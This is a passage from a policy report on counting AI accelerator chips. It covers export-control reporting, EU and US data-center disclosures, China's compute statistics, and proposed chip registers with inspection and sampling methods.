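But better algorithms also help companies with large fleets, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A new method that lets a small company match last year's best model also lets a large lab build a better one. If new dangers appear first in the most capable models, chip counts can still show where to look for them, but they are much less useful for preventing older capabilities from spreading. Heim and Leonie Koessler therefore suggested in 2024 that regulators use training compute as a first filter, then judge the risk by testing the models it picks out. That seems the most defensible use of hardware data,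 though it works only if someone can check the compute figures.

### Can knowing more make a race worse?

Publishing fleet sizes could make AI development more dangerous, even if it revealed no trade secrets. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They found that the danger grows as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

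In the model, each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

score = capability − safety level

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A setting called enmity describes how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

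For example, two teams might have capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1 and an enmity of 1. If neither knows even its own capability, the best choice for each is a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If each knows both capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, because a reckless rival could overtake it if it were any more cautious. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises to 67%. The risk is higher in closer races, at 90% for a lead of 0.1 and 20% for a lead of 0.8.

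This result is weaker evidence against disclosure than it appears. If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so the average risk is again 67%. In this example, all the extra danger comes from teams learning their own capability. Real labs already know their own fleets and can read Epoch's estimates of everyone else's. A lab's capability also depends on its researchers and algorithms, not only on the size of its fleet.

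The model also leaves out agreements, which are a major reason to count chips. If the two teams could bind themselves to a safety level of 1 and verify each other's compliance, the risk would be zero and the more capable team would still win. Each team would have an even chance of a safe victory, compared with one in four if they raced without knowing their capabilities. The timing of the agreement matters because, with an enmity of 1, a team that already knows it is behind would lose either way and so gains nothing by signing.

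## What must companies already report to governments?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires AI companies to report how many chips they own. But companies must report related figures, such as the number of chips in an export sale, the electricity a data center uses or the computation that went into a model. Officials keep most of these figures confidential, so a government can know a good deal more than the public.

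| Duty in force | What it counts | Who reports | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licenses | Chips in a proposed sale | Exporter | Commerce Department |
| US export filings | Goods in each shipment leaving the country | Exporter | US agencies; the public gets totals |
| EU data-center database | Energy, water and capacity of each site | Operator | European Commission and national governments; the public gets totals |
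| EU AI Act | Computation and energy used for each model | Developer | EU and national regulators |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans and incidents | Developer | The public sees the plans; the state gets the incident reports |

### Licenses and customs records

To sell advanced AI chips to China, a company needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that this requirement has also covered sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries since November 2023. Exporters must also notify the government before selling certain chips just below the performance limit, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

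A license application states the product, quantity, value and buyer, so BIS has the quantity for every sale that needs a license. But most sales don't need one. For example, a chip that goes from a packaging plant in Taiwan to a data center in Virginia needs no US export license, and by Epoch AI's count most of the world's AI compute goes to the United States.

Exporters generally file a record of each shipment that leaves the United States, with its value, quantity and customs code. These filings are confidential, but the government publishes totals for each code. The totals are a poor guide to chip numbers because bare accelerators, accelerators on circuit boards and complete servers fall under different codes, each of which also includes ordinary computer hardware. Only the first six digits of a code are standard across countries, so more detailed categories often don't match.

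The quantity may also refer to servers instead of chips, so an analyst has to estimate the number of chips by dividing the shipment's value by an assumed price per chip, as outsiders do with Nvidia's revenue. A $300 million shipment could contain about 6,700 GPUs at $45,000 each or 12,000 at $25,000. Individual shipment records can be much more informative than the totals, as the Malaysian records of Megaspeed's 17,544 GB300s showed. But a chip that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States doesn't appear in US export filings.

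### Selling H200s to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below a set limit. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A GB200-type Blackwell GPU performs 5,000 trillion, so its TPP is 40,000 and it doesn't qualify.

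To get this treatment, the exporter has to give BIS:

- the number of units of the chip it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there
- data showing that the sale won't delay any US order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from them
- evidence that its exports of the chip to China and Macau will total no more than half of its US shipments, measured in TPP
- details of the buyer's security and customer screening, and a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places
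- confirmation that an independent US laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military use. The rule's introduction describes the 50% cap in terms of shipments, while the binding text uses TPP. For a single chip model, the two measures are equivalent because every chip has the same TPP.

The exporter has to tell BIS its actual US sales, which analysts can only estimate. If Nvidia had shipped 1.8 million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 900,000 to China. CNAS (2026) estimated that the cap would allow almost that many. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, gives 890,000, based on US sales of a little under two million H200s and comparable AMD chips.

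The H200 rule therefore makes vendors report the kind of figure they withhold from the public. The count runs from the first US shipment to the date of the application, so BIS could subtract one application's total from the next to get the number sold in between. BIS gets these figures only for older chips. Vendors can't use the rule to sell Blackwell GPUs to China, so they don't have to report how many they have sold in the US.

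CNAS calls the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. That seems right about remote users, because a US official can hardly watch who logs in to a Chinese data center. The cap should be easier to check. The laboratory tests must take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the country, and Covington & Burling's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) presumes they would then face a 25% tariff. Customs officials would have their own record of the imports to compare with the exporter's figures. The laboratory may test only a sample from each batch, so it can confirm what the chips can do but not how many there are.

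Determining which chips are for "end use in the United States" is harder. If Nvidia went by the location of the customer's headquarters, as it does in its financial reports, chips an American company installed in Malaysia would wrongly raise the cap on sales to China. BIS says it will routinely check exporters' statements. However, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressured staff to speed up the approvals.

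### Rented computing and new chip designers

Until November 2026, US rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 that export controls didn't cover selling computing power over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 19, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

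Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or 300 GB200-type GPUs (just over four of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks). Data centers that work together as one system count as one. Operators that were already renting out more than this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they may face export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online stores.

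To comply, an operator has to know how much computing its Chinese customers use, including those that rent through a foreign subsidiary. License applications should give BIS its first regular information on the chips Chinese companies rent, though only from operators that apply.

The same rule requires a license for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips for US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS could therefore receive a record of the chips that Microsoft or Google adds in Malaysia, while knowing less about their much larger US fleets.

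The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also gets some information from foundries, the factories that make chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced reporting on orders from newer customers, who may be more likely to divert chips. Foundries must file these reports, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. The rule is meant to catch front companies that order chips for banned buyers. It doesn't produce a count of Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia is a long-established customer.

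### The cluster reports that Washington gave up

The United States came closest to counting fleets in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report any large computing cluster they had or acquired, including its location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, or about 50,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision. A company with 400,000 H100s split evenly among ten separate sites would not have had to report any cluster.

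In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule to require quarterly reports from companies above the thresholds for clusters or models. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never finished the rule.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office, would have required even more fleet data. It set a limit of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027 for many countries, with exceptions for trusted companies. A large US cloud company could have earned the right to build in most of the world if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. A company with 1 million H100-equivalents could have put up to 70,000 in a country such as Malaysia. To check that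 limit, BIS would have needed to know the size of the company's total fleet and how much of it was in Malaysia.

Companies were to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, after protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Neither this rule nor the cluster reporting lasted long enough to show whether companies would report their fleets accurately.

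### Europe's confidential database

The EU requires operators to report on their data centers, but not to say how many accelerators they have. The requirement applies to each data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. That is enough power for roughly 400 H100s. Operators report electricity and water use, among other things, to a European Commission database. They also report server capacity, but on a scale designed for ordinary servers.

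The Commission sees the figures for each site, but the public sees only totals for each country (The Journal). A confidentiality clause in the 2024 regulation that set up the database keeps the site figures from the public. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traced the clause to Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which had both asked for the same new article during the public consultation. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause "unlawful" and urged the Commission to remove it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

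The companies wanted to keep the figures from competitors and campaigners. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* quotes DigitalEurope's concern that the Commission might have to release the data in response to requests from "competitors and NGOs". A site's electricity use could show a competitor, for example, how quickly the site is filling up with servers. But the EU directive behind the database already requires operators to publish information about their data centers, except for business secrets. The 2024 clause goes further and makes everything in the database about an individual site confidential. It is hard to see why figures such as a site's water use should always count as secret.

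The Commission's 2026 proposal for a sustainability label could make some information about individual sites public, but a label on energy and water efficiency would reveal little about the number or type of chips at each site.

The database is also incomplete. In the first round, only about a third of the data centers that the Commission expected to report did so. The Commission therefore can't get Europe's total just by adding up the entries.

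### American surveys and state laws

The United States has no such database yet. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, began voluntary trial surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It asked each company for data on at least one data center. The EIA's *EIA launches pilot survey on energy use at data centers* (2026) lists electricity use and server information among the topics. The EIA told senators in April that it planned to follow these trials with a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

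On November 27 the EIA proposed an annual national survey, starting in 2027, of data centers designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, enough for roughly 800 H100s. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, at an average cost of about $830 each. The notice doesn't specify whether companies would have to respond. The EIA would publish only combined figures.

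If the survey collected data on metered electricity use, the results could be used to check the national estimate by Smith and colleagues directly. If it also collected the power capacity of the equipment, the EIA could calculate average load. For example, a site with 100 megawatts of equipment that used 438 gigawatt-hours in a year would have had an average load of 50%. Neither figure would show how many chips the site had, but together they would make that number easier to estimate from electricity use.

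Utilities could supply some of the missing data. Congress passed a bill on December 1 that requires the EIA to add computing sites to an existing electricity form, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The article also reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a requirement for utilities to report to a register of large loads any customer that uses 50 megawatts or more. A data center would need about 38,000 H100s to use that much power.

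Utilities may be a better source than data center operators, who often don't answer government surveys. Martinez (2026), in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*, found that less than a third of companies had responded to a state agency. Utilities already have the meter readings and have less reason to hide them.

Texas also passed a law in 2025, SB 6, that requires large customers to tell their utility if they are seeking similar electric service elsewhere in the state and might drop one request if they get the other. The law could make the state's queue of power requests more realistic, but it won't reveal duplicate requests in other states, such as Oklahoma.

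### What developers report about their models

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how much computation they used for training, how long it took and how much energy the model consumed. They must give this information to the EU's AI Office or national regulators on request. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Developers who haven't measured energy use can estimate it from the computation, but such an estimate adds almost no new information.

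A voluntary code of practice that goes with the Act includes a more revealing form. It asks for training time both in calendar days and in "hardware days", such as the number of days of work by an H100. Dividing one by the other gives the average number of chips in use:

average number of chips = hardware days ÷ calendar days

If a developer reports using 10 million H100-days on a model over 100 calendar days, it used an average of 100,000 H100s. This average is probably the closest the EU can get to fleet data from AI developers, but it covers only the chips used for that model and leaves out those that serve customers or run other experiments.

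The American state laws require companies to report less about hardware. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but not to disclose their actual training compute. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

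None of the three laws requires a developer to report its chip fleet. An Illinois auditor might ask for records of computing use to check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, but the developer could pass the audit without counting its chips.

### How China counts its computing power

Unlike the United States, China publishes a national total for AI computing capacity. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported 788 exaflops of "intelligent" computing capacity at the end of June 2025. An exaflop is a million trillion operations per second. The figure is for operations on 16-bit numbers and equals the capacity of about 800,000 H100s.

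Chinese officials have measured AI computing capacity at different numerical precisions. They put it at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, measured with 32-bit numbers, and at 748 exaflops three months later, measured with 16-bit numbers. Most of the apparent eightfold increase came from the change in precision, because AI chips are many times faster with 16-bit numbers.

The ministry also counts "standard racks", each representing 2.5 kilowatts of power. It reported 10.85 million of them in use in mid-2025, or about 27 gigawatts. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks draws about 120 kilowatts, so it would count as 48 standard racks. The ministry's total covers all kinds of computing, so it is even less informative about AI chips than the exaflops figure.

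Epoch AI's estimates for China at the end of 2025 add up to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips. That is more than twice the ministry's figure for six months earlier. Some of the gap must be growth, but some could be smuggled chips that their owners never reported. Outsiders can't tell how much is which, because the ministry's published totals don't break capacity down by chip model or owner.

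### What each capital could find out

U.S. officials could learn how many H200s Nvidia had sold in the United States from its license applications. For Blackwell chips, they would have to ask Nvidia, as the Commerce Department did about Megaspeed. They could not look up how many chips Microsoft or Meta has in American data centers, because no current federal rule requires either company to report it. Proposals for a chip register aim to fill this gap.

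The EU has less information about chips but more about models. The AI Act applies to any model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. If Anthropic trains a model in Indiana and offers it in Europe, the EU's AI Office can ask how much computation the training used, while Indiana has no similar law. The European Commission could estimate the number of chips in European data centers from their power use, but only for sites that have reported, and it would have to guess how much of the equipment is for AI.

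The Chinese government could probably get a detailed count of the chips in many of the country's large data centers, since it owns the three main telecom companies and has considerable power over private companies. It would have more trouble counting smuggled chips, because their owners may not want to declare them.

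## Could regulators keep a register of chips without exposing trade secrets?

A chip register would record each accelerator's identity, owner and location. A government could probably keep one without exposing most trade secrets, because it would not need to include prices, contracts or what the chips are being used for. The number of chips is still sensitive, since it would reveal a vendor's average price. The risk to companies therefore depends mostly on who can see the register.

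### What the register would record

Each entry needs an identifier unique to one chip. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into a chip, which an inspector can read through software or on the chip itself (Shavit 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider basic serial numbers too weak, because a determined cheat might copy one onto another chip. They suggest a secret digital key inside the chip, or a fingerprint based on tiny differences that arise in manufacturing. The H100 already has a key of this kind, but it is unclear how well it would withstand an attack by a government.

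Each entry should cover one package, not one die, or a Blackwell total could again be off by a factor of two. The register also has to track each package throughout its life.

| Event | Who reports it | What changes in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Packaging plant | A new entry with an identity and a model |
| Sale | Vendor and buyer | The owner |
| Installation or move | Owner | The location |
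| Resale | Seller and buyer | The owner and location |
| Failure | Owner, and the vendor if it replaces the chip | The status; a replacement gets its own entry |
| Scrapping | Owner and recycler | The entry closes |

If the buyer and seller both report each sale, a mistake or lie by one of them shows up as a mismatch. With such a record, investigators who found a Gigabyte server in Shanghai could have looked up the last company that accepted responsibility for its chips, but they would still have had to find out how the server got to China.

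Shavit would start the register before packaging, at the factories that print the dies. Wafers and dies would then travel under a chain of custody, with the last holder responsible for any that went missing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei, which had ordered through front companies. A register that began at TSMC's packaging plants would have missed any of those dies that Huawei packaged elsewhere.

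### Four designs

Researchers have proposed several registers, mostly as part of systems for checking international agreements on AI. One proposal comes from Scher and Thiergart, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In November 2025 the institute also published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the research organization RAND, proposes another register.

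| Design | What owners declare | Who must report | How inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Each data-center chip, with updates when an owner resells or damages it | Mainly data-center operators; possible exemption for individuals | Random inspection of chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Each chip and its location, with updates on sale | Chip owners and data-center operators | Counts of a random sample, with cameras if needed |
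| Baker and colleagues | Ownership of large clusters; a list of single chips is optional | Owners of thousands of chips | Random checks from manufacture to destruction |
| Draft treaty | Location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers | Governments, for every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Continuous monitoring and inspections |

The designs differ most in how many owners they cover. Baker and colleagues want to oversee only large-scale AI, so a university with 200 GPUs would have nothing to report. The draft treaty would cover that university because its limit is 16 H100-equivalents, which a single server with eight Blackwell GPUs exceeds. Scher and colleagues chose that limit partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. They also calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, the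 amount above which the treaty would ban training.

The treaty would also require governments to update their registers every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, they would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, except in emergencies. A country that only wants to know where its chips are could leave out the approval step.

Scher and Thiergart think a register could be running in less than a year, given political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks, though they have low confidence in this estimate. No country has shown such will so far, but the estimate suggests that technology isn't holding a register back.

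### Balancing the books

A regulator with records of production and ownership can check whether the totals match. For example, if a group of countries starts a register on January 1 and their plants package 10 million accelerators during the year, the regulator can check whether the ownership records account for all 10 million.

| | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Packaged | 10,000,000 |
| Less exports to countries outside the group | −1,000,000 |
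| Less failures that ended in certified scrapping | −200,000 |
| Less declared stock in warehouses | −600,000 |
| Less declared stock in data centers | −8,100,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 |

Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium, and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". They expect it to differ from zero, because plutonium sticks to pipes and instruments aren't exact. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so that error could hide enough plutonium for about ten bombs.

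Chips are easier to balance. They come in whole numbers, so the remainder should be zero if everyone reports correctly and on time. They also have serial numbers, so the regulator would know which 100,000 chips were missing and who last had them. It might find that 60,000 had shipped in the last week of December to buyers who hadn't yet reported them, and that owners had thrown away 30,000 broken ones without telling anyone. If one distributor had last held the other 10,000, inspectors would know to visit it first.

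The easiest way to cheat would be to overstate how many chips have failed. Meta reported roughly 200 faults in GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, a rate of about 8% a year, although many of those GPUs presumably returned to use after a repair. If an owner of a million chips declared that 5% had died when only 4% had, 10,000 working chips would be missing from the register. The draft treaty would count every broken chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, and would ban the resale of its parts without permission. This would annoy companies that repair and resell hardware, but some rule of this kind seems necessary.

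The balance also depends on an honest starting count, the baseline problem any agreement would face. The balance works best for chips registered on the day they leave the packaging plant.

### Checking 300 chips

If an owner secretly sells some chips and leaves them off its declaration, the balance won't add up. To catch an owner that keeps declaring chips it has sold, inspectors can pick entries at random and ask to see the chips.

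If a share m of the declared chips is missing, and inspectors check n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − m)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one missing chip. That chance is almost the same for a fleet of 10 million chips as for one of 100,000, but 1% is 100,000 chips in the larger fleet and only 1,000 in the smaller.

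| Share missing | Missing from a declared 10 million | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 29,956 |

The regulator can use the first round of checks only to decide whether it needs a second, because the sample is too small to show how many chips are missing overall. If 3 chips are missing in a sample of 300, the best estimate for the whole fleet is 1%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. In a declared fleet of 10 million, that is 20,000 to 290,000 chips.

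Inspectors also have to choose individual chips at random rather than choosing buildings. Suppose 100 data centers each declare 10,000 chips, but one of the data centers is empty. If inspectors save on travel by visiting ten sites and checking 30 chips at each, they have only a 10% chance of visiting the empty one. Choosing the same number of chips, 300, at random from the whole list would take them to about 95 of the 100 sites. Shavit suggests that owners could instead send the selected chips to a neutral inspection site, which would also keep foreign inspectors out of the data centers. Remote checks might replace some of the visits if chips could provide proof of their location.

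Inspections must come at short notice, because owners who learned a week ahead which chips inspectors wanted to see could borrow replacements or move the same chips from site to site. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

Shavit's own sampling formula is meant to catch a forbidden training run, which is harder than finding a missing chip. It assumes that each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is working on, which today's chips don't do. Shavit calculated that catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 checks a year worldwide. At 1,000 checks per inspector a year, that is 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

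Those figures are based on 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The number of checks rises with the world's total computing power, which has probably already passed the total Shavit assumed. With 45 million H100-equivalents, the middle of the range estimated earlier for September 2026, the checks would require about 350 inspectors. If the limit were 10^26 operations, they would require about 35, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips.

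### Who should see what?

A government could require companies to publish their chip counts, or it could collect the counts in confidence and either keep them private or publish only combined totals after a delay.

| | Companies publish counts | Confidential register | Delayed, combined totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps investigators trace a smuggled chip | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Improves public estimates of energy use | Yes | No | Yes |
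| Reveals a vendor's average price | Yes | Only if it leaks | Roughly, and late |
| Lets outsiders check the government | Partly | No | Partly |

Confidential filing is the least novel of the three. Nvidia already has to report its US shipments of H200s to the Commerce Department in order to sell them to China. A register would extend this requirement from one older chip to all chips, and from sales to ownership.

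The regulator could do the balance and the random checks with only each chip's identity, model, owner and site. It wouldn't need the price, and it would need to know who rents the chips only if it also wanted to check a training run. The contents of the register would then be much less valuable to a rival than a lab's models or algorithms, as Baker and colleagues point out, though a rival would still like to have them.

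Under an international agreement, some of this information would go to foreign inspectors, and cryptography could protect only part of it. An owner could file a hash of each entry, a short code that it can't later match to a different entry, and reveal only the entries that inspectors choose. But if a company had 100 sites of equal size and inspectors chose 300 entries at random, they would learn of about 95 of the sites and get a fairly good picture of which chip models the company owns. Hashes would keep most serial numbers private, but protecting the company's other secrets would depend mainly on the inspectors' honesty and the rules that bind them.

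A register can also be too secret. The EU's data-center database treats everything about an individual site as confidential, even its water use. A chip register could avoid this if the law set a level of access for each item of information instead of for the whole register.

### Statistics that rivals already share

The chip industry has pooled its sales figures for decades. Companies send their monthly sales figures in confidence to World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body, which adds them up by product type and region and gives its members the totals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, publishes a headline figure every month as a three-month average.

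World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) is good evidence that chip companies will share sales figures if only totals are published, but weaker evidence that the big AI chip vendors would. Membership is voluntary, and Nvidia and AMD probably do not take part. Google and Amazon mostly keep the accelerators they design for their own use, so they would have few sales to report. The published categories are also much too broad to separate AI chips from other processors.

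A government can require companies to report information and still keep their answers confidential, as the US does with its economic census. Under the census law, known as Title 13, businesses must fill in the census, and an official who reveals a company's answers can go to prison for up to five years. The law also bars other agencies from using the answers against the company. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that this protection did not cover copies of census forms that companies kept in their own files, and let the Federal Trade Commission demand such copies from a paper company, St. Regis. Congress extended the protection to those copies the next year.

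Barring investigators from using the data lets companies answer honestly, but it would make a chip register useless for catching smugglers. A register would need its own rule, which might let officials use the data to enforce export controls and AI law but not to collect taxes or investigate mergers. The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what is needed. Under it, private chemical companies declare what they make, inspectors can check those declarations, and detailed rules protect business secrets.

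Statistics offices also have ways to test whether a total reveals too much about one company. The US Census Bureau uses the p-percent rule, which is based on how closely the second-largest company could estimate the largest one's figure. Suppose that in one quarter Nvidia sells 2 million accelerators, Google makes 600,000 for itself and everyone else makes 300,000. The total is 2.9 million. Google can subtract its own chips and estimate Nvidia's sales at 2.3 million, which is 15% too high. If the office requires an error of at least 10%, it can publish the total. If everyone else made only 100,000, Google's estimate would be 5% too high, and the office would have to withhold the total or combine it with another quarter's.

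A pooled total would always reveal a lot about Nvidia, because Nvidia is so much of the market. But if rivals could only infer Nvidia's figure with an error of 15%, they would do about as well as Epoch AI does for each generation of Nvidia's GPUs, so Google would learn little that it couldn't already estimate. Delaying publication would also help, since buyers negotiating over Rubin would gain only a little from last year's average for Blackwell.

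Researchers who estimate energy use now have to buy analysts' chip counts. A yearly figure for the combined rated power of all the chips in each country would be more useful to them, though it wouldn't measure how heavily the chips were used.

### Leaks and target lists

Companies and governments may fear that hackers could steal a register, or that an enemy could use it to choose which data centers to bomb or sabotage. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though each could have attacked the other's. The locations of many of the largest data centers also aren't secret, since analysts can see them in satellite images.

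This reply works well for the biggest sites but less well for the rest. Stealing a list would save an attacker a lot of work searching satellite images for a site with 5,000 chips. The fear is plausible, since Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in known places, where they would be easier to disable if a country broke the treaty. A government could reduce the risk by keeping the addresses separate from the rest of the register, on a system with no internet connection.

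### Cost and chips already sold

Cost is probably the weakest objection. Data-center operators already track hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars per unit, and Shavit considers them well placed to report it. If an inspector costs $300,000 a year, including travel, 350 of them would cost about $105 million. Nvidia earns that much in about two hours, but it is roughly twice what the United States was spending each year to enforce its export rules. A legislature would therefore have to find new money or charge the vendors a fee. A register meant only to find missing chips would need far fewer inspectors.

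Chips already in use are harder to register. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands had been sold and that governments might be unable to find many of them. There are now many millions. Scher and colleagues would first require owners to report their chips and compare those reports with the sales records of vendors and server makers. They would add satellite images, electricity data, interviews with technicians, rewards for whistleblowers and payments to owners who hand in their chips, including broken ones.

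They would also begin with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could be misused the soonest. By their figures, 10,000 H100s need little more than a day to perform 10^24 operations, while 100 need almost four months. The treaty's text requires a complete register within 120 days, but in an appendix they expect registering clusters of 16 H100-equivalents to take until the second year. The later date seems more realistic. They also estimate that smugglers have taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s to China, and the present owners of those chips have little reason to declare them.

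Scher and colleagues argue that regulators should track old chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This is correct for their purpose, a ban on all large training runs. A country that mainly wants to stop new smuggling could start with new chips and lose little.

### Countries that stay out

A register can't cover a country that refuses to join. Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them, while chip sales between members would normally go ahead. Access to chips would be a reason to join. Countries outside the treaty could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors could monitor how the chips were used.

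This gives the members a lot of power over a country that imports all its chips, but less over China, where Epoch AI estimates Huawei made about 800,000 accelerators in 2025. Shavit suggests watching the supply of lithography machines to detect new chip factories, which would help with factories that haven't been built yet.

TSMC does most of the world's advanced chip packaging in Taiwan, but China would object to any treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a solution already used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the United States.

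Even without China's cooperation, a register kept by the United States and its allies would show which American-designed chips had disappeared after their sale and who had them last.

### Small clusters

If small owners don't have to report, smugglers will pose as small owners. A thousand front companies that each bought 15 H100s would have 15,000 between them, and none would reach the draft treaty's limit. Shell companies that buy small batches are already one of the main smuggling routes in CNAS's estimate. Scher and colleagues ask governments only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor such sales because they don't expect many loose chips to remain, which looks optimistic.

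A better rule would require vendors and distributors to register every sale of a data-center chip, however small, but require only large owners to report on their fleets afterward. A university with 200 GPUs would have no paperwork to do until it resold them, and the regulator could still notice if a thousand new companies with the same address bought chips.

The limit should also apply to the total number of chips an owner has, not the number in each building. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centers. Even if this made training 30% more expensive, a government that wanted to break an agreement could afford it. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be hard to pick out among the world's many other data centers. They conclude that inspectors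 should track chips instead of looking for buildings. Baker and colleagues likewise treat all the chips an organization controls as one cluster, wherever they are.

### What a government could do with the list

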